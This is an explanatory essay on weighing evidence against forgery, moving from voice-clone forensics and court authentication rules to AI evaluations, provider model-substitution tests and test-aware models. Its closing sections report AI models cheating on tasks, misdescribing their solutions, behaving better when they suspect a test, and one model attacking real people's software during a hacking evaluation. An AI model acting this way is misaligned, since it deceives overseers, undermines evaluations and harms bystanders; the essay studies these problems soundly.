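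The reduced variation would be dangerous in calibration. In the earlier example with bell curves centred on 0.5 and −1.5, a standard deviation of 1 gave a likelihood ratio of 7.4 at a score of 0.5. If synthetic data had the same averages but a standard deviation of 0.8, the slope would rise from 2 to 3.1 and the ratio to about 23. An examiner would then report the evidence as about three times as strong as it was. Milne and colleagues say that synthetic speech can't replace real data in forensic applications, and recommend it only for controlled research on mismatched conditions.

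A researcher who uses a voice clone as a substitute for its target's real speech labels the two as the same speaker, but in a test of attacks, the system should reject that pair. If a laboratory calibrated its system on clones labelled as the same speaker as their targets, it would be training the system to accept clones. Every validation report should therefore state how the laboratory labelled these pairs.

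### Validation against a forger who adapts

A validation set of ordinary clones represents a forger who takes the first result the software gives. If the forger in the case could have made many clones and chosen among them by testing, the set needs clones chosen in a similar way. Otherwise the examiner will overestimate how well the detection test works.

When testing a detector, the number of cloning programs matters more than the number of clips. Suppose a detector reliably catches clones from all 16 programs in a test. Even if those programs were a random sample, the result would be statistically compatible with failure on as many as 17% of programs, whether the test included a hundred clips from each or a million. To learn anything about unfamiliar software, the laboratory has to keep whole programs, not just some clips from each, out of the detector's training and calibration data.

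A forger also doesn't choose a cloning program at random. Suppose a detector passes 95% of human recordings, 1% of clones from each of nine programs and 40% of clones from a tenth. On average across the ten programs, it passes 4.9% of clones, so a pass appears to favour human speech by about 19 to 1. Against a forger who knows to use the tenth program, the ratio is only about 2.4 to 1. When a forger may have known the test, the examiner should report the result for the relevant program whose clones pass most often, alongside the average.

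The laboratory should choose the genuine recordings as carefully as the clones. They should include the known person on several occasions, in the channel and language of the case, with any clean-up that the questioned recording may have had. If only one sentence is in dispute, the laboratory also has to test the detector on single sentences. In one test by Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues, software had altered only 10% of the speech. A detector still classified the origin of the recordings almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance at detecting the alteration. A detector with a low error rate on whole recordings may therefore miss a short edit.

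If police obtained the recording before a detector existed, a forger can't have tuned the recording to fool that detector, although a clone tuned against an older detector may sometimes mislead the newer one too. A laboratory should also repeat its validation as cloning software changes and state the date of its results.

### When to report that origin is inconclusive

Malinka and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding whether a detector's result belongs in a report. The laboratory checks whether the recording falls within the conditions on which it has validated the detector, including language, channel, compression, length and background noise. If the recording falls outside those conditions, the laboratory collects genuine and synthetic recordings that resemble the case, then validates and calibrates the detector on them. If it can't get representative recordings, it reports that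 the origin is inconclusive.

This is a sound default, but a detector's two possible results need different data. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of genuine recordings of human speech made under the case conditions. Nobody knows which software the forger used, so the detector's chance of flagging the clone could be anywhere from 20% to 95%.

| Result | If it catches 20% of clones | If it catches 95% of clones |
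|---|---|---|
| Flagged as synthetic | 10 to 1 for synthetic speech | 48 to 1 for synthetic speech |
| Not flagged | 1.2 to 1 for human speech | 20 to 1 for human speech |

A flag is useful evidence across the whole range, but a pass may be worth almost nothing, since a forger who can adapt will try to make recordings that pass. An examiner who can't rule out such a forger should normally report a pass as inconclusive, however strong the detector's score.

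A flag can be inconclusive too. Its likelihood ratio in favor of synthetic speech can't exceed 1 divided by the false alarm rate, because no detector catches more than 100% of clones. That limit is 50 at a false alarm rate of 2%, but only about 3 at the 34% that Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues found for processed human speech. If an examiner doesn't know whether someone cleaned up the recording, a flag may therefore be weak evidence that the speech is synthetic.

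"Inconclusive" is different from a likelihood ratio of 1, which is a measured result. An examiner who has no suitable data doesn't know the ratio, and should state next to the figure for LR*D* that LR*F* is unknown.

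## Evidence that does not depend on resemblance

When LR*F*, the ratio for the known speaker against a clone, is unknown or close to 1, the court needs another kind of evidence. In the Pikesville case, that evidence was an email account and some internet searches. Evidence helps against a forger when it is harder for the forger to produce than a resemblance.

Suppose a telephone company's record of a call turns up in 90% of cases in which the known person really spoke. How strongly it counts against forgery depends on how often such a record would also turn up, by luck or because the forger arranged it, if someone had cloned the voice. If that happens in 1.8% of forgeries, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.018, or 50.

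If a court starts with even odds between the speaker and a forger, a voice comparison with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds even. The call record raises them to 50 to 1 in favor of the speaker, a probability of 98%. The table shows how the result changes if the record is easier to fake.

| Share of forgeries in which the record turns up | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the known person spoke |
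|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 50 | 98% |
| 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 90% | 1 | 50% |

The value of such evidence depends on how hard it would be for the people who might have forged this particular recording to produce it. A stranger would find it hard to place a call from the speaker's telephone, but someone who lives in the same house would not. A forger who gets hold of the telephone may also find recordings on it from which to clone the speaker's voice, so a court can't always treat the call's origin and the voice's similarity as independent and multiply their likelihood ratios.

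### Custody and call records

The Delhi High Court dealt with a dispute of this kind in September 2026. The property company BPTP accused Nitin Naresh of demanding money from one of its representatives by telephone, and offered a recording of about 12 minutes. Webindia123's *Delhi HC orders CBIs CFSL to examine disputed audio in BPTP case* (2026) reports that Naresh denied the conversation had taken place and said the recording could be a clone of his voice. The judge made no finding on either claim. He ordered the parties to give the Central Forensic Science Laboratory the original recording and the device allegedly used to make it, and gave the laboratory four weeks to report.

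The judge also asked for the recording's hash value, a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Changing the file changes the code, so matching hashes show that two copies are identical. But a clone has a hash too, and the hash shows only that nobody has altered the file since the hash was first calculated. A custody record likewise is reliable only from the first person who can be trusted.

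Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material convincing enough to produce an indictment. The government later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication was revealed in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established whether the informant used AI. Even a perfect custody record would not have exposed the fabrication if it began when agents received the material.

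Because Naresh denied the whole conversation, the telephone company's records could be better evidence than his voice. A record of a 12-minute call between the two telephones would contradict him, and a forger with no access to the network would have needed a real call of the right length. But the record would not show what anyone said, and someone could pass off a voice clone as the recording of an innocent call. The lack of any record would count against the recording, unless the two men had used an internet service.

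Other metadata is much easier to fake. A caller can falsify the number that appears on the receiving telephone, and anyone who holds a file can change the date stored in it. The law professor Rebecca Delfino (2025) warned American rule-makers that metadata checks and witness testimony may fail to detect AI manipulation. She is right about metadata inside the file, but records kept by a company with no interest in the dispute are harder to tamper with.

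### Signed recordings

The C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) technical standard gives a media file a signed history. The recorder or editing program writes a statement of how it made the file, calculates a hash of the content, and signs both with a private key, which a forger can't learn from recordings of the voice. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which a certificate links to a device, program or account. The check fails if someone has altered the sound or the statement.

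A valid signature shows that a particular device or account signed the file and that the file has not changed since, but it doesn't show that the speech is genuine. Someone could play a cloned voice through a loudspeaker into a signing recorder, which would validly sign an accurate recording of fake speech. A telephone that signed its incoming calls would do the same if the caller used a cloned voice. A forger who steals a key or takes over an account can sign anything. The person checking the signature also has to decide which certificates to trust.

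Some digital signatures include a timestamp from an independent service. The timestamp proves that the file existed by a certain date, so it can rule out a forger who had no motive, or no suitable software, until after that date.

A missing signature is weak evidence of forgery while signing is rare. If 2% of genuine recordings carry a signature and no forgeries do, its absence favours forgery by only 1 / 0.98, or 1.02 to 1. For a police camera that signs 99% of its recordings, the ratio is 100 to 1. That figure applies only to files taken straight from the camera, because many websites discard the signed history when they process an upload. Signing also helps people who want a recording to be believed more than it hinders people who plan to deny one, since someone making a threat is unlikely to choose an app that signs the recording.

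### Calling back and live challenges

When the questioned sample is a live call, the person who receives it can hang up and dial a number already known to belong to the claimed speaker. To pass this check, a forger would have to control that line as well as copy the voice. American courts accept a similar argument under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(6), which lets a party authenticate a telephone conversation by showing that someone called the number assigned to a particular person and that the circumstances, including self-identification, indicate that this person answered.

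Calling the supposed speaker back on a known number proves only who controls that number. The check fails if the forger has moved the number to another phone, forwarded its calls, or supplied the number. If the evidence is an existing recording, the supposed speaker can only confirm or deny that it is genuine, and may have reasons to lie.

A live challenge tests whether the caller can respond to something unpredictable. If the caller has to repeat six words drawn at random from a list of 2,000, there are about 64 billion billion possible sequences, so nobody can have prepared the answer. This defeats a forger who has only finished clips. Text-to-speech cloning can produce the words, but the forger has to type them first. Suppose 95% of genuine callers answer within two seconds and 5% of forgers who type do. An answer within two seconds then has a likelihood ratio of 19 in favor of a genuine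 caller over a forger who types.

Real-time voice conversion removes this advantage. The forger repeats the words, and the software changes the voice as the forger speaks. If such forgers also answer in time on 95% of calls, the ratio falls to 1. The challenge still proves that somebody is producing the speech now, but not whose voice it is. A tester could ask for something the software does badly, such as whistling or singing, but this amounts to an origin test, and it will weaken as the software improves.

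Asking for information that only the real person knows is a sounder approach, because copying the person's voice doesn't supply the answer. A family might agree on a password, for instance, though it stops working once a forger has overheard it. A forger may also be able to find the answer to a question about a pet or a birthday on social media.

### Watermarks that someone else can add

A forger can avoid the hidden watermarks described earlier, or damage them, so a missing watermark is weak evidence of human speech.

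A detected watermark seems to be much stronger evidence that a recording is AI-generated, but people can forge watermarks too. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine recording may be able to imitate the watermark or run the recording through a program that adds it. An honest person could also add a watermark unintentionally by cleaning up a noisy recording with an AI tool that marks everything it produces.

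Suppose a detector wrongly reports a watermark in one in a million unmarked recordings and detects it in every clone made with the software. If nobody ever added the mark to genuine recordings, a detection would favour synthesis by a million to 1. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody added it to a genuine recording, the ratio can't exceed about 1,000 to 1. As with voice comparison, even a small chance of deliberate imitation limits the strength of the evidence, however accurate the detector is. A watermark therefore shows that a file probably passed through a marking process, but an investigator still has to find out when and why.

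### Voice identification in American courts

American courts admit voice evidence on much less than this. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(5), a witness may identify a voice, live or recorded, if they have ever heard it in circumstances that connect it with the alleged speaker. The party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find it genuine, and the jury decides whether to believe it.

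Recognition works reasonably well when the alternative is another person's natural voice, but it adds little when the alternative is a clone. In the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, listeners were only about 1.2 times as likely to answer "same person" for the real speaker as for a clone. Those listeners were strangers to the voices, and a close relative might do better, but former students of Eiswert also mistook the Pikesville clone for their principal. The law professors Wang, Cerrone and Sevier observe that the federal rules assume, without saying so, that judges and juries can tell genuine media from synthetic, or at least notice when their judgement is failing (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026).

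The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which proposes changes to the federal rules, describes a draft rule for this problem, Rule 901(c), in its May 2026 report (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026)). A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. The party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. At this second step, testimony from a witness familiar with the real thing would not ordinarily be enough, because the witness may sincerely mistake a fake for it.

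Suppose the first step leaves a 25% probability that the recording is genuine. A witness's recognition with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises this to 29%, still short of the standard. An independent item with a ratio of 50 would then raise it to 95%. Under the draft, parties would therefore have more reason to look for evidence that is harder to fake.

The rule's main weakness is that it covers only generative AI. Someone can also forge a confession by splicing together genuine words, and a party who suspects forgery may not know which method the forger used. The Texas fabrication might have fallen outside the rule for that reason. The burden should depend on the evidence of fabrication, regardless of the tool used.

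A separate proposal, Rule 707, covers acknowledged AI output that a party offers without an expert, such as a speaker comparison score from a technician who only ran the program. The revised draft would apply the reliability requirements for expert testimony to this output and would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system. Under the accompanying note, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case, which is similar to the approach in the 2021 consensus on speaker comparison.

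Neither rule was in force in late 2026. The committee published an earlier version of Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, but in May 2026 it held back the revised text for further study. It is keeping the draft of Rule 901(c) in reserve and planned to consult technical experts on both rules at its autumn meeting. Since then, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

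The committee is waiting on Rule 901(c) mainly because few courts have had to deal with deepfakes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge. That is a reasonable argument against a rule that would burden every trial, but the survey could count only cases where somebody raised the issue. Brinsa notes that the rule-makers learned of the Texas fabrication from one judge's survey response, and that nothing in the public record suggests a forensic examination had caught it.

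### Genuine recordings that the speaker calls fake

As people learn about cloning, a person caught on a genuine recording can more plausibly deny it. Lawyers call this the liar's dividend. A bare denial is weak evidence of forgery. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 disputed recordings are forgeries, that everyone impersonated in a forgery denies speaking, and that half of the people who really spoke also deny it. The denials then cover 10 forged recordings and 495 genuine ones, so a denial raises the probability of forgery only from 1% to 2%.

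Courts have mostly refused to act on a bare claim that evidence is fake. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) summarises *State v. Amyda*, in which the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a conviction based partly on a video of sexual abuse. Police had never recovered the device or established the file's digital history. The victim recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the defence offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video. Her testimony concerned resemblance, but to private details that few forgers would know. It would have been weaker evidence that the video was genuine if a potential forger had photographs of the room and the tattoo.

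*What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes similar advice from the Council that judges should not accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists, or dismiss it without consideration. The guidance cites *R. v. Medow*, in which an Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. The American draft's note adds that judges can already stop lawyers from suggesting, without any basis in the case, that no recording can be trusted.

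The person who alleges forgery should therefore carry the first burden, as the American draft proposes. Otherwise every party would have to prove that every recording was not a clone, and guilty speakers would benefit most. But an innocent person must be able to meet that burden. Somebody falsely accused may have only a compressed copy of the recording, no money for an expert and no idea who made it. Any of the following should be enough to start an inquiry: telephone records that show no call, proof of having been elsewhere, evidence that an enemy had recordings of the accused person's voice, or an unexplained refusal to hand over the original file.

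A sworn denial of a specific conversation is a harder case. It counts for more than a lawyer's remark that deepfakes exist, because the speaker risks prosecution for perjury, but someone facing a long sentence may well take that risk. The American draft leaves open whether such a denial would be enough. The judge in Delhi ordered an examination after Naresh denied the call and asked for one, apparently without requiring evidence that anyone had cloned his voice. This is sensible when the other side holds the device and can easily hand it over, because the order delays a genuine recording by only a few weeks.

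After the first showing, the burden should shift to the party relying on the recording, who usually has better access to the original file, the device and the people who handled it. Admitting the recording doesn't settle how much weight it deserves. In a criminal trial the prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a jury that thinks the recording could reasonably be a clone should not convict on it alone.

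## AI evaluations that compare outputs with references

Developers often compare an AI system's outputs with examples of what a good system would produce, to learn what the system can do or how it will behave. A customer who pays for a particular model may compare the answers they receive with answers known to come from that model. In both cases, the system's output is the questioned sample and the examples or known answers are the reference samples, as in a speaker comparison. Whether a forger would spoil the comparison depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

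### Resemblance as the goal and as a sign

Suppose a company needs one page of a manual in French. If the page it receives matches an excellent translation, the page is excellent, whether the translator worked it out or copied it. Because resemblance is the goal here, a forger who achieves it has given the company what it needs.

If the company then uses that page to decide whom to hire for the rest of the manual, it is treating the match as a sign of skill, though a translator who had seen the reference could have produced it without any. The page and its score haven't changed, but the company now wants to know about the page's maker. The question could be who made it (identity), what else the maker can do (ability) or how the maker will behave in other circumstances (disposition).

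In a single test, matching a reference can be both the goal and evidence of something else. A quiz marks an answer correct if it matches the reference answer, and for that question only the match matters. The total score is also evidence of how well the system would answer questions outside the quiz.

### When a high score is weak evidence

The argument against relying on such a score has three premises:

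1. The score measures how closely the outputs resemble the references.
2. Whoever or whatever produces the outputs can learn what the references are like.
3. Training or selection on that score, or on a similar one, has shaped some producers that lack the property of interest.

If all three are true, some producers without the property can score about as high as producers that have it, so a high score does little to distinguish them.

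How little depends on how common such producers are. Let *S* now mean that the producer has the property, *D* that it lacks the property and nothing has shaped it towards the references, and *F* that it lacks the property but something has. The earlier formula then applies without change:

1/LR = (1 − *q*)/LR*D* + *q*/LR*F*,

where *q* is the share of shaped producers among those that lack the property. In most disputes about a voice, *q* is small, because few people would clone it. For AI models *q* is often close to 1, since developers routinely train models on examples of good answers and then keep the versions that score best.

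Each premise can fail. The first is false if the evaluator checks the property directly, for example by running a program to see whether it computes the right result. The second is false if, after training, the evaluator writes new tasks that aren't just variations on old ones. The third is the hardest to check, because a developer seldom knows which models lack the property. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model that they know lacks the property and seeing how it scores.

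Training on good examples is also how models usually acquire the property, so a developer may have good reason to think that most well-trained models can do the task. That belief belongs in the prior odds, and the similarity score adds little to it.

### Imitation models and ability

In 2023 several groups reported that they had nearly matched ChatGPT by training small, open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in the same way. They used up to 150 million tokens (words or parts of words) of data, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online.

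About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. Counting ties favors the imitation models, but the result still surprised the researchers. They had removed any prompt that shared too many word sequences with the training data, so the models could not have been repeating memorized answers. They had also removed coding prompts, because crowd workers could not judge those answers reliably.

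The researchers measured style separately by comparing each model's answer with ChatGPT's answer to the same prompt. They also compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which serves the same purpose as a second genuine recording of a speaker.

| Compared with a ChatGPT answer | Model before imitation | Imitation model | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
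| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in words | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

These figures give likelihood ratios for whether ChatGPT wrote an answer. When the reference answer has a list, a list in the questioned answer favours ChatGPT over the original model by 83 to 13, a ratio of about 6.4. Against the imitation model, the ratio is 83 to 81, or 1.02. If the alternative source were equally likely to be either model, the combined ratio would be about 1.8.

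On tests with definite answers, covering general knowledge, factual questions and coding, the imitation models did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Adding more ChatGPT conversations didn't help, but starting with a larger model did. In one example, the researchers asked how one machine-learning method improves on another. The imitation model's answer gave an overview, then a list and a summary, as ChatGPT's did, but its content was completely wrong.

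So the raters' preferences depended too little on whether the answers were true. The trends were the same when GPT-4 replaced the human raters, which suggests that the problem was not just careless crowd workers. A rater who doesn't know the answer has to judge by signs such as confidence and clear structure, which the models had learned to produce.

The experiment also contains a partial counterexample. The researchers trained some models on ChatGPT's answers to about 6,000 short factual questions similar in form to those in a benchmark called Natural Questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on that benchmark.

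| Starting model | Before imitation | After training on general conversations | After training on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow training cut the larger model's 11-point gap with ChatGPT by 7 points, while training on general conversations widened it. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that copying one specific behaviour is far easier than copying a model's general abilities.

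It's less clear what the 7 points represent. Six thousand questions can't have covered many of the facts in the benchmark, so the training probably taught the model to use the short form that the marking expects when giving facts it already had. Gudibande and colleagues hold a similar view of such training in general. The marking required an exact match with a reference answer, so a model that had learned to chat might lose points by putting a correct answer in a sentence. This could explain part of the fall from 20 to 15. The targeted test was much better than the raters at detecting missing knowledge, but it also partly measured form.

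The experiment shows that people can rate a model and its imitator about equally even when the imitator lacks much of the model's knowledge. It doesn't rule out that a model could gain another's abilities by training on its answers. These models are old and small, the researchers used a simple training method, and they expected that broad imitation could succeed with a far larger and more varied dataset.

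A recent example suggests that checking the work still matters with much stronger models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026), a LessWrong post, describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to take a forbidden shortcut. The automatic graders marked some of its solutions as cheating. Peralice read the model's explanations of those solutions, which resembled an honest programmer's, and at first concluded that the graders had bugs. Only a closer look at the code showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions in ways that mattered.

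### Whether a provider serves the advertised model

Many companies sell access to language models that other companies developed. The customer sends text to the provider's computers, at an address called an endpoint, and receives only text in return. A provider could save money by substituting a smaller model or a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. The customer wants to know whether the text came from the model the provider advertised, which is a question of identity, as in a speaker comparison.

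Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this. The customer sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several replies to each prompt from both. For any two replies to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates

distance = average agreement among the references + average agreement among the questioned replies − 2 × average agreement between the two sets.

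Suppose two replies from the genuine model agree in 12 of 50 positions on average. If the provider serves the same model, its replies also agree with one another, and with the references, in about 12 positions, so the distance is about 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. Now suppose the provider's replies agree with the references in 12 positions but with one another in 20. The distance is then 12 + 20 − 24 = 8. Each reply is as close to the references as a genuine one would be, so scoring replies one at a time would not reveal a problem, but the test detects that they vary too little. Gao and colleagues found this kind of pattern in samples from the company Perplexity, whose version of one model appeared to give less varied replies than the original.

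To decide whether a distance is too large to be due to chance, the customer can pool the two sets of replies, split them at random and recalculate the distance. Repeating this many times shows how large the distance tends to be when there is no real difference.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%, at a false alarm rate of 5%. If we treat the median as a rate, a failed test favours an altered model over a faithful one by 0.774 / 0.05, or about 15 to 1, and a passed test favours a faithful model by 0.95 / 0.226, or about 4 to 1. The test almost always detected the substitution of a different model, but for some pairs from the same family it did so only about 75% of the time.

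In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, run by nine companies, that served versions of Meta's Llama models. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's. Some differed from Meta's published model as much as an entirely different model would. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of Together AI's endpoints passed. The researchers disclose this interest and say that no provider learned of the work before its release.

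A failed test shows that the replies are distributed differently from the reference. The cause could be a deliberate saving, a disclosed optimisation or a programming error, so a failure does not show that the provider cheated. The test also has to allow for harmless differences. Gao and colleagues counted an endpoint as faithful if its replies were consistent with either of two standard levels of numerical precision, much as a speaker examiner has to allow for differences between two telephone channels.

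#### A provider that wants to pass

The figures of 15 to 1 and 4 to 1 are values of LR*D* for altered models that nobody had adjusted to pass the test. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how well Gao's test and several others work when a provider tries to save money without the customer noticing. They first compared genuine models with quantized copies.

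| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| A classifier trained on samples of both models' text | 49–52% correct, where guessing gives 50% |
| Asking the model what it is | Often gives the family name, but correct about size or quantization less than 5% of the time |
| General knowledge benchmark (MMLU), Llama-3-70B | 78.2% for the genuine model, 77.8% for the quantized copy |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond), Llama-3-70B | 29.6% for the genuine model, 33.2% for the quantized copy |
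| Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens | The most sensitive method, but many providers don't release these numbers |

Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate for unrelated models and about 80% accurate for larger and smaller models of the same series, so the classifier result is not a general failure of classifiers. A provider that uses a quantized copy hardly has to imitate anything, because the copy is already almost identical to the genuine model.

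A provider can also serve the genuine model for most requests and a cheaper one for the rest. When 20% of the replies came from a quantized copy, Gao's test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate. Passing and failing therefore both had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

Collecting more samples should help the customer detect partial replacement. Because the distance behaves like a squared difference, replacing only a fifth of the replies reduces it to 0.2², or 4%, of its value under full replacement. The random error in the estimated distance shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of samples, so the customer would need about 25 times as many to keep the same chance of detection. That would raise the cost of Gao and colleagues' most expensive test from $0.93 to about $23. A customer can afford this, but a court can't obtain 25 times as much of a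 disputed recording.

But the larger test would have two problems of its own. First, it would be more sensitive to harmless differences between providers' software. Cai and colleagues note that honest copies of the same model can already differ considerably, and found that replies from different services never matched exactly over 100 prompts, even with randomness turned off. Second, the calculation assumes that the provider treats every request alike. If the provider can recognise a test and answer it with the genuine model, the customer won't learn what other customers receive, however many samples they collect.

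The two papers also disagree about Gao's test when no one is mixing replies. Cai and colleagues found that for smaller models it detected quantization less than 20% of the time, well below Gao's median of 77.4%. That median includes watermarks and coarser quantization, which may be easier to detect, but Gao and colleagues also report good results for the type of quantization that Cai and colleagues used. A customer should therefore measure the detection rate for the specific model and kind of substitution.

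*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. It combines Gao's test with a second method that identifies models by their characteristic replies, and finds that the two broadly agree. It warns that passing Gao's test does not certify that a reseller is faithful, because the test covers only the samples collected. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests 16 models from ten families and treats three questions separately: whether the model is the advertised one, which model it is if not, and what share of the requests a substitute answers. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) studies whether a provider could train a weak model to pass as a strong one. A value of LR*D* from ordinary substitutions would not apply to such a model.

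Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test is reliable against a determined provider, and they recommend evidence of provenance instead. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can attest to which program and model it is running. In Cai and colleagues' trial, using one reduced the total output of a busy server by less than 3%. The customer has to trust the maker of the processor, and the provider has to agree to use the protected area. As with a signed recording, the evidence exists only if somebody set up the system beforehand.

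### Models that suspect a test

Developers also use tests to predict whether a model will behave safely when people rely on it. They place the model in a situation that offers, say, a forbidden shortcut, and compare its actions with what a well-behaved system would do. The reference is a standard of conduct, and developers want to learn the model's disposition. The test measures only its conduct under test conditions, so they have to infer how it would behave elsewhere.

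The second premise looks increasingly true for these tests, because current models often recognise them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading companies' models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in its account of the findings, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

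That percentage has to be compared with how often the same model considers the possibility in ordinary use. If it did so in 90% of ordinary tasks, the thought would be only 0.96 / 0.90, or 1.07, times as likely in a test as in real use. A model that always suspected a test might always be cautious, in which case the test would predict its behaviour well. Suspicion can make behaviour differ between tests and ordinary use only if it is more common in tests or comes with some knowledge of what the tester wants.

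The mathematics of forgery applies here with the roles reversed. The tester acts as the forger, trying to make an artificial situation look real, and the model acts as the examiner. The difference between a model's rates of misbehaviour in tests and in use can't exceed the total variation distance between the two kinds of situation as they appear to the model, so more realistic tests lower that limit. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly lists simulated deployment among its methods, along with fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

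#### How much suspicion changes behaviour

In its November 2026 report on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tried to measure whether awareness of a test has any effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), another LessWrong post, quotes the figures. Investigators examined the model's internal states during automated tests of its behaviour, and a judge scored each run from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal states link awareness of a test to a concrete choice or action. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of runs, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

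The 43% and the 96% come from different tests and measure different things. A model can consider that it may be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic's measure is closer to what matters because it requires a link to a choice. It also doesn't rely only on what the model writes, which is important because awareness of being evaluated is "not always verbalized", as Anthropic said of an earlier model in June 2026. But the score depends on a judge's reading of internal states, and that reading may be wrong. Cheema also points out that the report gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. A model might refuse a harmful request that it would otherwise have carried out, or be more careful with a harmless one.

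The direct way to test whether a model behaves differently under evaluation is to change only what it is told about the task. Peralice took a task on which models often cheat and added a line at the start saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

These rates show how much weaker a clean record can be as evidence when a model cheats less in tests. A model that cheats in 34% of runs, whether or not it has been told about a test, would complete ten runs without cheating about 1.6% of the time, so ten clean runs favour a model that never cheats by 64 to 1. If the cheating model's rate falls to 7% in tests, it would complete ten clean runs about 48% of the time, and the same record would favour the model that never cheats by only about 2 to 1.

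Peralice calls the result very tentative. It comes from a few days' work on one obviously artificial task, and the 34% is the rate without the extra line, which may differ from the rate in real use. The model also cheated on a task from an ordinary benchmark that had exploitable flaws, so its good results on the artificial tasks were a poor guide to how it would treat flaws that nobody had planted.

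*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a larger study at OpenAI, found a difference in the opposite direction. It compared how six models behaved in safety tests with how they behaved in similar situations from real use, where an agent met a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle. All six behaved worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

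Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating the test's real objective changed the results substantially, and stating a false one shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. In terms of the three premises, knowing what the references were mattered much more than knowing that outputs were being compared with them. This may also help explain peralice's result, since the added line told the model that the benchmark measured behaviour, but one sentence on one task is too little evidence to be sure.

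A test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is. To correct for this, a developer has to measure how testing changes behavior for each model and type of test, rather than assume that every model behaves better when tested.

#### Good and bad behaviour as evidence

In July 2026, during an AISI test of its hacking ability, Mythos 5 attacked software belonging to real people who had nothing to do with the task. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. Either would lead to good behaviour in the test, so the test can't show which explanation is right.

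AISI's own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. In repeats of the situation, it also frequently attacked when, asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. This counts against dismissing the attack as a move in what the model took to be a game.

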